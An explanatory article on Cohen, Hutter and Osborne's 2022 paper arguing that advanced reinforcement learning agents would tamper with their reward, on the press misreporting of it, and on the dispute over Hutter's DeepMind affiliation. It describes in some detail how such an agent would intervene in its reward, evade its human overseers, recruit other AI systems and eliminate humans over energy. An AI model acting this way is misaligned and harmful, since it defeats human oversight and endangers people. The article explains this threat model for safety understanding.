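# Press coverage of Michael K. Cohen's 2022 paper on AI agents and reward, and the dispute over its DeepMind affiliation

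## What the paper argued, and under which assumptions

In August 2022 *AI Magazine* published a paper arguing that, if certain assumptions hold, a sufficiently advanced artificial agent would take control of its own reward, with catastrophic consequences for people. In September news outlets reported this as a warning from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that AI will eliminate humanity. DeepMind replied that it had no part in the work and that one author's listed affiliation with it was an error.

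Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) published the twelve-page paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* in a magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers. Michael K. Cohen, the lead author, was then a doctoral student in engineering at Oxford, supervised by Maike Osborne, Professor of Machine Learning, who is listed on the paper as Michael A. Osborne. According to a talk notice from the University of Maryland, Cohen went on to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and became a scientific adviser to LawZero, an AI safety organisation. Marcus Hutter works on the mathematical theory of ideally intelligent agents and held posts at both DeepMind and the Australian National University. AIML (2025), a machine learning institute in Adelaide, still listed him in both posts three years later.

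### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to choose actions that bring more of it. In The Conversation, where academics write for the general public, Cohen and Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to divide a stream of patients between two untested treatments so as to cure the most. Choosing a treatment is the action and a cured patient is the reward. At first, the doctor doesn't know how the choice of treatment affects whether patients are cured. Programs built on this principle have since beaten people at chess and Go. Their designers hope that if the agent receives reward only when it does what they want, the actions that bring the most reward will be the ones they want.

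Mumby (2023), in *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI at Commons Committee*, reports that Osborne described two dogs to a House of Commons committee in January 2023. The first, in Paris in 1908, was given a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine, and began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. A better rule for handing out steak would have stopped this. The second dog finds the cupboard where its owner keeps the treats. Better rules don't help in that case, because the dog no longer needs the owner to get them.

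"Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" is about AI agents that act on the sensor, operator or machine that delivers their reward instead of doing the task the reward stands for. This intervention is also called wireheading or reward tampering.

### The box and the camera

The argument starts from an ideal case for the designers, in which a magic box displays an always accurate number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and software passes the number to the agent as its reward. A chess program can start with the rules of chess, but nobody has a complete set of rules for the real world, so this agent must learn from experience how its actions change the number.

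The agent soon has a record of past rewards to explain. The distal hypothesis is that reward depends on the state of the world that the designers care about, here the number on the box. The proximal hypothesis is that reward depends only on the signal that reaches the sensor, here the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, and both hypotheses fit the past data equally well.

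The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a card reading "1" in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent will receive 1, because its reward is whatever number the camera sends. No experiment could favour the distal hypothesis, because the reward the camera sends always matches the proximal prediction.

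An example with invented figures, not taken from the paper, suggests how far the expected gain from running the test can exceed the possible loss. Suppose the box will keep showing 0.4, the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 10%, and 10,000 steps remain, with a reward at each. By holding up the card, the agent loses at most one step's reward of 0.4. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the card raises every later reward from 0.4 to 1, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 600. With the same rewards and number of steps, the test is worth running even if the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1 in 10,000.

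The argument doesn't depend on the box being magic. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news item about the paper, describes an agent whose reward comes from a camera that detects human smiles. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

### Four assumptions that lead to tampering

Many agents would never run the test with the card. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a long interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen went through the paper's six assumptions in order. The first four concern whether the agent runs the test.

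1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human does. Cohen's example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well it has to spend the early rounds working out what earns points.
2. It weighs the value of learning rationally. If it thought one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and had five rewards left to collect, a test would be a waste of effort. With two plausible hypotheses and a long future, a cheap test is the sensible choice.
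3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Experiments that would separate the two hypotheses are cheap.

The assumption about bias is the one that most obviously depends on the setting. Cohen expects it to fail for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than "there is a planet, with a computer on it, and reward comes from a record of chess results on that computer", and a program that has only seen chess positions has no basis for the longer one. An agent that does useful work in the world already needs a model of computers and cameras, so the hypothesis that its reward comes from a camera adds little complexity.

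One of the podcast's hosts suggested that designers could train the bias in by putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that this message would also have to reach the agent somehow, perhaps when someone presses a button. A longer version of the proximal hypothesis would then remain possible, in which reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. But he said that enough measures like this might make the proximal hypothesis too cumbersome for the agent to consider, and that he would be interested to see people look into it.

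### Two more that lead to extinction

Under the assumptions described so far, the result is a useless machine with a card over its lens, and its owners would switch it off. The machine becomes dangerous only when the last two assumptions also hold.

One assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, quotes the authors' example of an agent that, with little more than an internet connection, could set up unmonitored helper programs, one of which could buy, steal or build a robot to replace the human who enters the rewards. The other assumption is that an advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent wherever winning is possible.

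According to the argument, an agent that tampers and gets switched off collects very little reward over the long run, so its best plan is to tamper in a way that nobody can undo. When the podcast's hosts asked Cohen why the agent would not just overwrite the number in its own memory, he said it might, but it would still have to stop people from changing the number back. The agent also never reaches a point where its reward is safe enough. If more effort can cut the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, an agent that maximises expected reward makes the effort. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans all threaten the camera, and using more energy can always protect it a little better. People need some of that energy to grow food, and Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would leave no energy for humans to survive on.

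According to the paper, other AI systems would make poor guards because any system advanced enough to help would have the same incentive to take over its own reward. To win them over, the stronger agent would only need to offer to secure their rewards along with its own.

Someone can therefore accept the four assumptions about testing but reject either of the last two, and expect machines to cheat but not to cause extinction. The University of Oxford item makes the same distinction, qualifying the contest over energy with a separate "subject to two assumptions." The assumption about possible actions is the more contestable of the two. It puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks a takeover is impossible, which is hard to prove for an agent with open access to the world.

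### Ways out

The argument does not apply to an agent that violates any of the assumptions. The abstract on the AAAI's website lists five approaches (myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning) along with what Cohen and colleagues call "our biggest concerns with them". Cohen discussed all five on Hear This Idea.

A myopic agent counts only the rewards in its near future, so experiments are less likely to be worth the reward they give up. If the invented example is cut from 10,000 steps to five, the expected gain from the test falls from 600 to 0.3, less than the 0.4 the agent might lose by running it. Cohen worries about where to set the limit, because an agent maximising reward over an hour might find a way to break the clock. One of his own designs therefore seals the human operator in with the agent until the episode ends, so that none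 of the agent's actions can affect the outside world while its rewards still count.

Risk aversion addresses the assumption about rational learning. Cohen's pessimistic agent keeps several models of the world that fit its past experience and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. Some model will predict disaster for a drastic new plan. When every option looks bad, the agent hands the decision to a human mentor. In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) proved that for any given novel event that the mentor would never cause, a sufficiently pessimistic, idealised agent trained with that mentor's help would probably avoid causing it.

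An imitation learner predicts what a human would do and does the same. No human has ever taken over the world, so an accurate copy of one shouldn't either, and Cohen told the podcast he would be happiest if everybody stopped at imitation learners. But people want machines that outdo humans. Quantilization is a compromise in which the agent imitates only how a human acts in, say, the best 10% of cases as measured by reward. It fails when the selection is too extreme. An imperfect imitator may give some bizarre action a one-in-a-million chance merely because it cannot rule it out, and an agent that selects for the best one-in-a-trillion outcome can then reach actions no human would take.

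Inverse reinforcement learning drops the reward signal and has the agent infer a goal from human behaviour. The same ambiguity arises, because the recordings fit two readings. The people may have acted for their own purposes, or so that a record of human-like behaviour would end up on the agent's computer. Cohen thought an agent might be somewhat more willing to dismiss the second, proximal reading in this case, but he expected broadly the same problem.

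The workable options are pessimism, imitation and myopia, but all three appear to make a system less capable, according to the University of Maryland notice for a later talk by Cohen. That gives developers a reason to avoid them, and it may be why Cohen and Hutter also wanted policymakers to consider a ban on agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

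### What "likely" means

When Cohen announced the paper on Twitter, he wrote that "an existential catastrophe is not just possible, but likely". The Independent quoted this line in *‘Existential catastrophe’ caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns*. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Cohen's sentence began with "Under the conditions we have identified", so he was claiming that catastrophe is likely if the assumptions hold for an agent that somebody builds and runs, which is a separate question from how likely the assumptions are to hold.

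The gap between the two can be very wide. Take it, purely for illustration, that catastrophe is 90% likely once all six assumptions hold, and that the six are independent of one another. A reader who gives each assumption an 80% chance gets 0.9 × 0.8⁶, or about 24%, for catastrophe by this route. One who gives each a 50% chance gets about 1.4%. Both accept the same argument. (The assumptions are surely not independent, so neither figure is an estimate of anything.)

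On the podcast, Cohen described the argument as a way to "push uncertainty" about the future into the assumptions. He thinks those assumptions will probably hold and called the outcome likely in practice, though he acknowledged that agents this advanced might be 80 years away. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen*, he goes further than the paper's conditional claim and predicts tampering, and probably extinction, "without special design choices". This is a forecast about how people will build AI, and it needs support beyond the paper's argument.

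Two abstracts of the paper are in circulation, and neither mentions extinction. The paper's reliance on assumptions is easier to see in the one in the British Library's catalogue, where Cohen and colleagues write "Given a few assumptions, we argue", and close with approaches that "may avoid this problem". They also mention a similar failure in assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person whose goals it has to work out. The abstract on the AAAI's site has no such phrase. There they study "a formal idealized agent" and "find that it can never disambiguate the message from the referent", the message being the reward and the referent whatever the reward was supposed to stand for. A specialist will take "idealized" as a sign of assumptions, but a reporter on a deadline could easily miss it.

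## From a Twitter thread to headlines about the end of humanity

Reporters who covered the paper in September 2022 relied heavily on Cohen's own summary, a fifteen-tweet thread he posted on 6 September, about a week after publication. Kandra (2022), in *Research paper from Oxford and Google DeepMind says AI will replace humans*, reproduced the second tweet, in which Cohen wrote that "the key claim of the paper is in the title" before adding that the authors "further argue" that tampering with reward would have very bad consequences. The third tweet, which opens with "Under the conditions we have identified", includes the phrase "not just possible, but likely". Later tweets gave the argument about energy and food. The Independent quoted the end of that argument, "Losing would be fatal", where Cohen imagines people competing with something much smarter for the last available energy.

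The third tweet's only qualification is six words long, and someone who hasn't read the paper can't tell from it what the conditions are. The phrase is also ambiguous, because conditions that researchers have "identified" could be premises, which is what Cohen meant, or circumstances they have discovered in the world. BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy* (2022), a story on a consumer technology site, seems to treat them as discoveries. According to BGR, the conditions "show that the possibility of a threatening conclusion is stronger" than in earlier publications. BGR also listed as "chief among these assumptions" the statement that tampering would have very bad consequences, which the authors argue for rather than assume.

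The University of Oxford article on the paper was more careful. It introduces the subject as "AI that does not yet exist" and concludes that such agents would be a serious danger "subject to several assumptions". It describes an agent that becomes addicted to its own sensor "much like a heroin addict", but still thinks clearly and might "eliminate any real human" who could take the photograph off the lens. Cohen then asks whether lawmakers could make sure that nobody deploys such agents, and whether researchers could design agents that avoid the paper's assumptions. The article names neither Hutter nor DeepMind, so a reporter working from it would have had vivid material and the assumptions behind it, but no connection to Google to put in a headline.

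### Motherboard's story

Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, published the best-known story on the paper. It was out by 14 September, when a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, reproduced long extracts under Motherboard's headline. The headline uses "will" with no condition or "likely", although the summary at the top of the Slashdot extract includes "likely". Motherboard described the paper much more mildly in a follow-up, *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper Saying AI*, as a claim that AI "could feasibly wipe out humanity one day".

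Other outlets took their second set of quotations from the reporter's interview with Cohen. Cohen said that if resources were infinite, he would be "extremely uncertain about what would happen". With finite resources, he said, there is "unavoidable competition", and nobody should expect to beat "something capable of outfoxing you at every turn". He also said there was "no point in racing to this", because a race would rest on the mistaken belief that people know how to control such systems.

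Motherboard's explanation of the paper began with the wrong kind of AI. Cohen and his co-authors were writing about reinforcement learning agents, but Motherboard told readers that the most successful AI models of the day were GANs, or generative adversarial networks, and then moved straight on to the paper's idea that a future AI might cheat to get its reward. A GAN pairs two programs, one that produces images or text and one that grades them. The reporter may have chosen the example because the grade is a little like a reward. But the argument about the box and the camera doesn't apply to the image-making program, because that program doesn't act in the world. It has no camera whose workings it must guess at, no experiments to run and no future rewards to protect.

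Much further down, Motherboard did tell readers that the argument needs "a host of assumptions", almost all of which the authors consider "contestable or conceivably avoidable". But the reporter's examples would probably lead readers to dispute the wrong assumptions. The examples were that the program might resemble humanity, that it would surpass people in every meaningful way, that someone would let it loose, and that it would compete with people for resources. The second and third are loosely related to the paper's assumptions about beating weaker opponents and about the range of possible actions. The authors don't assume that the agent resembles humanity, though, and the competition for resources is one of their conclusions. The list also leaves out the paper's first four assumptions, which concern hypotheses or experiments.

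The story also quoted an objection from Khadijah Abdurahman, who directs We Be Imagining at Columbia University and had written about the use of algorithms in child welfare. Abdurahman was not worried about extinction by a superintelligent AI, which "seems like a fear of God", and pointed to systems already in use. Abdurahman argued that, besides being inaccurate and disproportionately labelling Black people as deviant, an algorithm that classifies a parent as unfit helps determine what kinds of family can exist at all. The reporter agreed, added examples from policing and welfare, and warned that a long-term view focused on extinction "risks losing sight of the present".

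This objection is about what deserves attention, not about the paper's reasoning. The harms Abdurahman described are the same whether or not Cohen is right, because software that scores families for risk doesn't plan over the long term or experiment with the source of its reward. Cohen partly agreed with the objection. He told Motherboard that perhaps people should be "more suspicious of artificial agents we deploy today", and added, "I think you can get there without the work in this paper."

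### What other outlets kept

On the day of the Slashdot post, the popular science site IFLScience ran a much better explanation. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, left out GANs and described the paper's thought experiment, including the test with the card and the two hypotheses. Felton also mentioned that the scenario requires an AI able to beat people at any game as easily as people beat a chimpanzee, which is close to the last of the six assumptions. But the subheading quotes Cohen's tweet only from "Our conclusion" onwards, with a capital O and no sign that earlier words were cut. The headline also credits the warning to a DeepMind scientist, although the quoted words are from Cohen, an Oxford student.

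Futurism also uses the clipped tweet as its subheading, but Tangermann quotes the full sentence in the text of *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will "Likely" Annihilate Humankind*. Near the end, he introduces a line from the paper with "If these assumptions hold true", though he hasn't mentioned any assumptions. He also writes that, according to the researchers, "there's not a whole lot we can do about it", but the paper ends with a review of approaches that might avoid the problem.

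BroBible's *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will ‘Likely’ Eliminate Humanity* kept the condition in Cohen's tweet and quoted the paper at unusual length, including the asteroids that the agent would have to deflect. It then described the work as a test of the "paperclip maximizer" theory, which it said "still holds". In that thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. Cohen and his co-authors ran no tests of any kind. Their argument also starts from a different fault, because their agent has to work out from experience what its reward depends on, whereas the paperclip machine pursues the goal its makers gave it.

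Most of these outlets quoted the phrase "Under the conditions we have identified" but did not list the conditions, so readers had no way to judge how likely they were.

### "Likely unavoidable"

The Independent quotes Cohen's sentence with its condition in the article, but calls the catastrophe "likely unavoidable" in the headline. That is a different claim, since a catastrophe can be likely because people are careless and still be avoidable if they take more care.

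The word may have come from Cohen, who used "unavoidable" both in the thread and in the Motherboard interview. He applied it to the competition for energy between people and an advanced agent that already exists, but in the headline it applies to the whole catastrophe, including the decision to build the agent. Cohen's questions to policymakers in the Oxford article would be pointless if nobody could prevent that. The Independent also described a safeguard, DeepMind's 2016 "big red button" framework for preventing machines from ignoring commands to turn off. Whether or not the button would work against the agent in the paper, a story that offers it as a safeguard doesn't support its headline.

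### A quotation that Cohen never wrote

The same story contains a plainer error. In Motherboard's article, a quotation from the paper ends with "Losing this game would be fatal". The reporter then concludes, outside the quotation marks, that even if such dangers are theoretical, they are a reason to pursue more powerful AI "slowly -- if at all". Slashdot reproduced the passage with the same punctuation.

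The Independent printed the Motherboard reporter's sentence as a quotation twice, attributing it to a different source each time. The subheading presents it as a warning from the "new paper". The body puts it straight after Cohen's tweet "Losing would be fatal", as if he had written it next. Felton quotes the same tweet and stops at "fatal". The most likely explanation is a copying error. The paper and the tweet have almost the same sentence about losing, so someone copying Cohen's version could easily have continued into Motherboard's next line.

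The sentence in The Independent is fairly close to Cohen's own opinion. He told Motherboard that the kind of agent the paper describes was "not a useful thing to develop" without serious work on how to control it. But the sentence covers all "more powerful AI", which would include more powerful imitation learners, for example, and he doesn't object to those. It also presents a reporter's opinion as the advice of a peer-reviewed paper.

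Other outlets repeated the advice. Kandra copied Motherboard's sentence almost word for word, without quotation marks. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote in *Scientists warn that superintelligent AI threatens humanity* that "the researchers" had suggested that progress on superintelligent algorithms should be "slowed or halted".

### Stories made from other stories

By 16 September some reporters were evidently working from one another's articles. *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future* (Das, 2022), in the Indian magazine Business Today, shares distinctive wording with at least four earlier pieces. Like Futurism, it describes machines "incentivised to break the rules their creators set". It also repeats The Independent's red button, Motherboard's GANs and the word "very" from BGR. BGR had paraphrased Cohen as saying that catastrophe is "not just possible,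 it's very likely", above an embedded copy of his tweet, which has no "very". Das reports that Cohen tweeted that it is "very likely to happen", and leaves out the tweet's condition.

Later coverage attributed several of Motherboard's own remarks to the paper or its researchers. To introduce some doubts about the paper, Motherboard's reporter had compared the fear of AI with the fear of alien invaders. Das attributed the comparison to the paper. Motherboard had mentioned GANs as background, but Business Today described them as the systems that might one day cheat and harm humanity, and ForkLog reported that the researchers had "based their work on" them. Das also turned Cohen's tweet about what would follow if AIs intervened in their rewards into a statement that AI "is intervening" in them.

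ForkLog also shortened Cohen's condition to "In these conditions", which a reader could easily take to mean the present state of the world. It wrote that a superintelligent AI "could malfunction", whereas the danger in the paper comes from the agent maximising its reward, as its designers built it to do. Minute Mirror, a Pakistani newspaper, cited Vice and reported that AI "can eliminate humanity".

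Sceptical coverage also relied on secondhand reports. Mind Matters' *Oh, Not This Again* (2022) dismissed the paper based on BGR's text, which had appeared on MSN by 15 September, and a 20 September story by Kevin Hughes with "WIPE OUT" in capitals in its headline. Motherboard had written that the paper envisions a zero-sum game between people and machines. Hughes wrote that it predicts one, and Mind Matters wrote that it "prophesies" annihilation. Mind Matters' main objection is that an algorithm can't "want" anything apart from human engineering, but the paper's argument doesn't require this, since engineers build in the drive to collect reward. At the end, the article reprints the paper's abstract, including the qualification "Given a few assumptions".

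The table lists the main stories. Shared wording suggests that Das drew on the Independent and Futurism pieces, which would mean both were online by 16 September.

| Outlet | Date in 2022 | Headline | Was the condition kept? | How DeepMind appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard, as extracted by Slashdot | By 14 September | "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity" | In the tweet, and in a late note on assumptions | Employer of a co-author |
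| IFLScience, by Felton | 14 September | "Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe 'Not Just Possible, But Likely'" | Cut from the tweet; one assumption described | Employer of the person giving the warning |
| BGR | By 15 September | "New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy Mankind" | In the embedded tweet; garbled in the text | Joint source of the paper |
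| The Independent | Probably by 16 September | "'Existential catastrophe' caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns" | In the tweet | Employer of the person giving the warning |
| Futurism, by Tangermann | Probably by 16 September | "Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will 'Likely' Annihilate Humankind" | In the tweet, and in "If these assumptions hold true" | Joint source of the paper |
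| BroBible | Undated | "Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will 'Likely' Eliminate Humanity" | In the tweet | Joint source of the paper |
| Business Today, by Das | 16 September | "Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future" | No | Joint source of the paper |
| TechStory, by Kandra | 21 September | "Research paper from Oxford and Google DeepMind says AI will replace humans" | In the tweet | Joint source of the paper |
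| ForkLog | Undated | "Scientists warn that superintelligent AI threatens humanity" | Reduced to "In these conditions" | Joint source, with DeepMind's denial |

Not all of the changes made the claim more frightening. Das's "might" is weaker than anything in Cohen's thread, and it is easier to defend than "will" in an unconditional prediction. But BGR's "soon" has no basis even in BGR's own text, where AI may rise up "one day".

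### The authors' own words

The words "annihilate" and "eliminate" in these headlines fairly describe the paper's argument. In the paper, the agent would seek to "eliminate potential threats" and remove humanity's capacity to interfere, "perhaps forcefully". Cohen and his co-authors call the likely result catastrophic and say that losing the contest for energy would be fatal. In a later essay, *AI x risk greater than 35 mostly based on a recent peer*, Cohen restates the paper's conclusion as the claim that such an agent "would cause everyone to die".

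Cohen and Hutter also left out the paper's assumptions when they summarised it for the public in one sentence. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, they write that "deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent" would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. A newspaper could have accurately reported that sentence as their view. It is still narrower than the claim in the headlines, because it concerns one kind of system, at a level of ability that nobody had reached, and depends on somebody choosing to deploy it. Most of the headlines used "AI" and "will" without any of these limits.

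## DeepMind's statement and the dispute over Hutter's affiliation

Many AI researchers hold both a company post and a university post. Typically the company pays the salary, and the university provides an academic title and students to supervise. In *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter dates his move to DeepMind in London to 2019 and describes himself as a senior researcher there and an honorary professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Honorary professors are usually unpaid. He lists DeepMind first but gives a contact address at ANU.

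*AI Magazine* printed both of Hutter's affiliations. Readers take the institution printed beside an author's name to be the place where the author did the work. An affiliation gives the institution some credit and alerts readers to an employer that might have an interest in the result, but it doesn't mean that the institution agrees with the paper. An author with two posts might list both on every paper, or only the one the work was done for, and readers usually can't tell which practice the author follows.

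### What DeepMind asked for

In Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, Motherboard reported that DeepMind had asked it to remove mention of the company from its first story. DeepMind said that the journal had listed DeepMind's name in "error" and was removing it, and that Hutter had contributed only in his university post. "DeepMind was not involved in this work," a spokesperson wrote, adding that the authors had requested corrections. The spokesperson also wrote that there was "a wide range of views and academic interests" at DeepMind, and that many staff hold professorships and do separate research through their universities. DeepMind declined to say whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions.

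Cohen asked Motherboard for a similar correction. Motherboard added DeepMind's statement to the original story as an update but kept the headline, because its policy is to correct headlines only for factual errors. DeepMind's attempt to have its name removed also led Motherboard to publish the follow-up, whose headline begins with "DeepMind."

The request went further than the alleged error justified. If the journal had printed the wrong affiliation, a note saying that Hutter did the work for ANU would have corrected the error. Removing all mention of the company from the story would have hidden that one of the three authors worked at a leading AI laboratory, which readers might reasonably want to know.

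### Employment, sponsorship and agreement

The argument over the headline conflated three questions: whether Hutter worked at DeepMind, whether DeepMind sponsored the paper, and whether it agreed with the conclusion. Hutter did work there, and DeepMind never denied it. DeepMind says it did not sponsor the paper. It would not comment on the conclusion, which is weak evidence either way, since a company whose staff hold a wide range of views may have no position on a particular argument.

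Motherboard's headline was "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". The part about DeepMind is true because Hutter worked there, and it would still be true if the journal had printed only ANU. It doesn't claim that DeepMind sponsored the paper or agreed with it, so Motherboard had no reason under its own policy to change that part. DeepMind could still fairly object to the emphasis. The lead author was an Oxford student, and mentioning only the second author's employer encourages readers to think that people inside Google had discovered something.

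The unconditional "will" in the rest of the headline was a better candidate for correction. Motherboard doesn't mention DeepMind or Cohen complaining about it, though its follow-up headline uses "Could End Humanity" instead.

The phrase "DeepMind researchers claim" is wrong even about employment, because only one of the authors worked there. The closest example is *AI may destroy humanity, DeepMind scientists claim in co-authored paper*, a news story reposted by Lifeboat Foundation that mentions Oxford only in the text. BroBible's "Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim" is more accurate because it also names the university where the other two authors worked. TechStory's "Research paper from Oxford and Google DeepMind" is worse because it presents the laboratory itself as a source of the paper, implying the sponsorship that DeepMind denied. None of these headlines states that DeepMind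 agreed with the conclusion, but readers who see that a paper is "from" a company will probably assume that the company endorses it.

### Was the listing an error?

Hutter's earlier papers with Cohen make it hard to believe that the "error" was a slip, such as somebody filling in the wrong box on a form. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argued that an agent that explores thoroughly enough to become optimal in every environment will be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous one. The paper listed Hutter under both ANU and Google DeepMind, and acknowledged funding only from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and the Australian Research Council. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), a paper about machines that learn by copying a human, listed DeepMind above ANU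 in Hutter's affiliations. Neither paper listed a DeepMind affiliation for anyone else.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), however, listed Hutter under ANU alone in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, and acknowledged the same two funders. Of the three papers, this one is the closest in subject to the *AI Magazine* article, since it starts from an advanced agent's incentive to seize power and intervene in the provision of its own reward. Nothing obvious about the work explains why DeepMind's name appears on two of the papers and not on the third. The most likely explanation is that Hutter and his co-authors listed his employers without much thought about which of them the work belonged to.

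That habit is compatible with DeepMind's claim that it was not involved, and the rest of the evidence mostly supports the claim. Hutter's co-authors were both at Oxford. The paper reports no experiments, so it needed none of the company's computers. It also continued research that Cohen and Hutter had pursued for years with outside funding. But Hutter could have worked on the paper during his DeepMind hours, and outsiders cannot check whether he did.

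*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper on the same subject, was by DeepMind researchers, including Hutter, so "DeepMind researchers claim" would have been a fair description of that paper. Hutter's list of his publications, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, gives DeepMind as the institution for some of his technical reports, including one from October 2022 on testing whether data points are independent. The list gives no institution for the *AI Magazine* paper, but this proves little, because it gives none for other journal articles either.

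DeepMind objected to the listing only after Motherboard's story appeared, about two weeks after the journal published the paper. It may have minded the headlines more than the listing, but a large company could also easily miss one line in a magazine for two weeks. In October 2022, a month after the dispute, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper on imitation with DeepMind still listed first among Hutter's affiliations. Perhaps DeepMind objected only when a paper embarrassed it, or perhaps nobody went back to a manuscript first circulated in February 2021.

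Cohen and Hutter's article for The Conversation came out in the same month. Hutter's author profile there describes him as an ANU professor and doesn't mention DeepMind, but this gives little support to the company's account because he probably didn't write the profile for the occasion. It mentions "over a hundred" articles, while his own website lists more than 200 publications, so the profile may well predate his move to London.

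The journal had not yet removed DeepMind's name from the paper when Motherboard published its follow-up, and whether it later did so is unclear. Neither the British Library's catalogue entry for the paper nor Hutter's list of publications gives affiliations.

DeepMind was probably right that the paper was not its work. But calling the listing an "error" is questionable, because Hutter had put the company's name on similar papers before. DeepMind probably meant that he should have used a different affiliation.

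### The comparison with Gebru and Mitchell

Motherboard was much more suspicious, and its follow-up compared DeepMind's request with Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team and in 2020 co-authored a paper on ethical problems with large machine learning models. According to WIRED (2021), a manager asked Gebru to confirm that the paper would be withdrawn or "cleansed of its Google affiliation". Gebru and Google disagree about how she came to leave the company in December 2020. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported an e-mail in which Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told colleagues that the paper fell short of the company's standard for publication. Dean said that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it was unwilling to do. Motherboard says that Google fired her, and cites a blog post in which Google employees wrote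 that the company had approved the paper internally before turning against it.

In response to Motherboard's first story, Gebru wrote on Twitter that she had once asked Google whether she could put her name on the ethics paper with a different affiliation, and "was met with laughter". Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, wrote that Google "had FULL say over what we published" while they worked there.

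Motherboard says that Google fired Mitchell "at the same time" as Gebru, but Mitchell's dismissal came more than two months later. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (February 2021) reported that Google had dismissed her after investigating her use of corporate e-mail. A source told Axios that Mitchell had been searching the company's correspondence for evidence supporting Gebru's claim of discrimination and harassment. Her dismissal was therefore connected to Gebru's, but the investigation was not about a publication.

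The comparison has some force, because in both cases a company owned by Alphabet wanted its name taken off an awkward paper. If Gebru and Mitchell are right, Google also refused its own ethics researchers the freedom that DeepMind's spokesperson described as normal, and their irritation is easy to understand. But their experience can't show that DeepMind was involved in Hutter's paper. Google and DeepMind were separate companies at the time and may have had different publishing rules.

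Hutter also had a second institution that the work could plausibly belong to, whereas Gebru's paper was clearly part of her job at Google. Google wanted Gebru's paper withdrawn or Google's name removed from it. DeepMind asked for changes to Hutter's affiliation and to a news story, and Vice doesn't report any attempt to make Hutter retract the paper or change its argument.

Another difference is that Hutter kept his job, while Gebru lost hers. His website, which has news from as late as 2025, still describes him as a senior researcher at DeepMind, and in 2023 he published a paper with Shane Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.) Hutter also kept writing about extinction with Cohen. He lists a joint report from 2024, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, under Open Philanthropy rather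 than DeepMind.

Motherboard concluded that Google will exploit the blurry divide between universities and companies to deflect criticism "when it suits the company". That is a reasonable reading of what happened to Gebru, but a weaker one of Hutter's case, because the paper criticised a type of agent that nobody had built, not a DeepMind product.

### What DeepMind has since said about extinction

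In April 2025, DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety under its own name. As Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune, DeepMind wrote that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity". Some experts told Fortune that nobody could properly evaluate such a forecast because the concept of AGI was too vague and its arrival too uncertain.

According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), the paper sorts the dangers into several kinds, including accidents and harm from many AI agents interacting, with no single system at fault. For each kind, it proposes measures for developers and policy changes. Legg told Axios that the technology "can and should be regulated". Cohen and Hutter had also appealed to policymakers, but the measure they had in mind was narrower and harsher, a possible ban on agents that plan over the long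 term among people.

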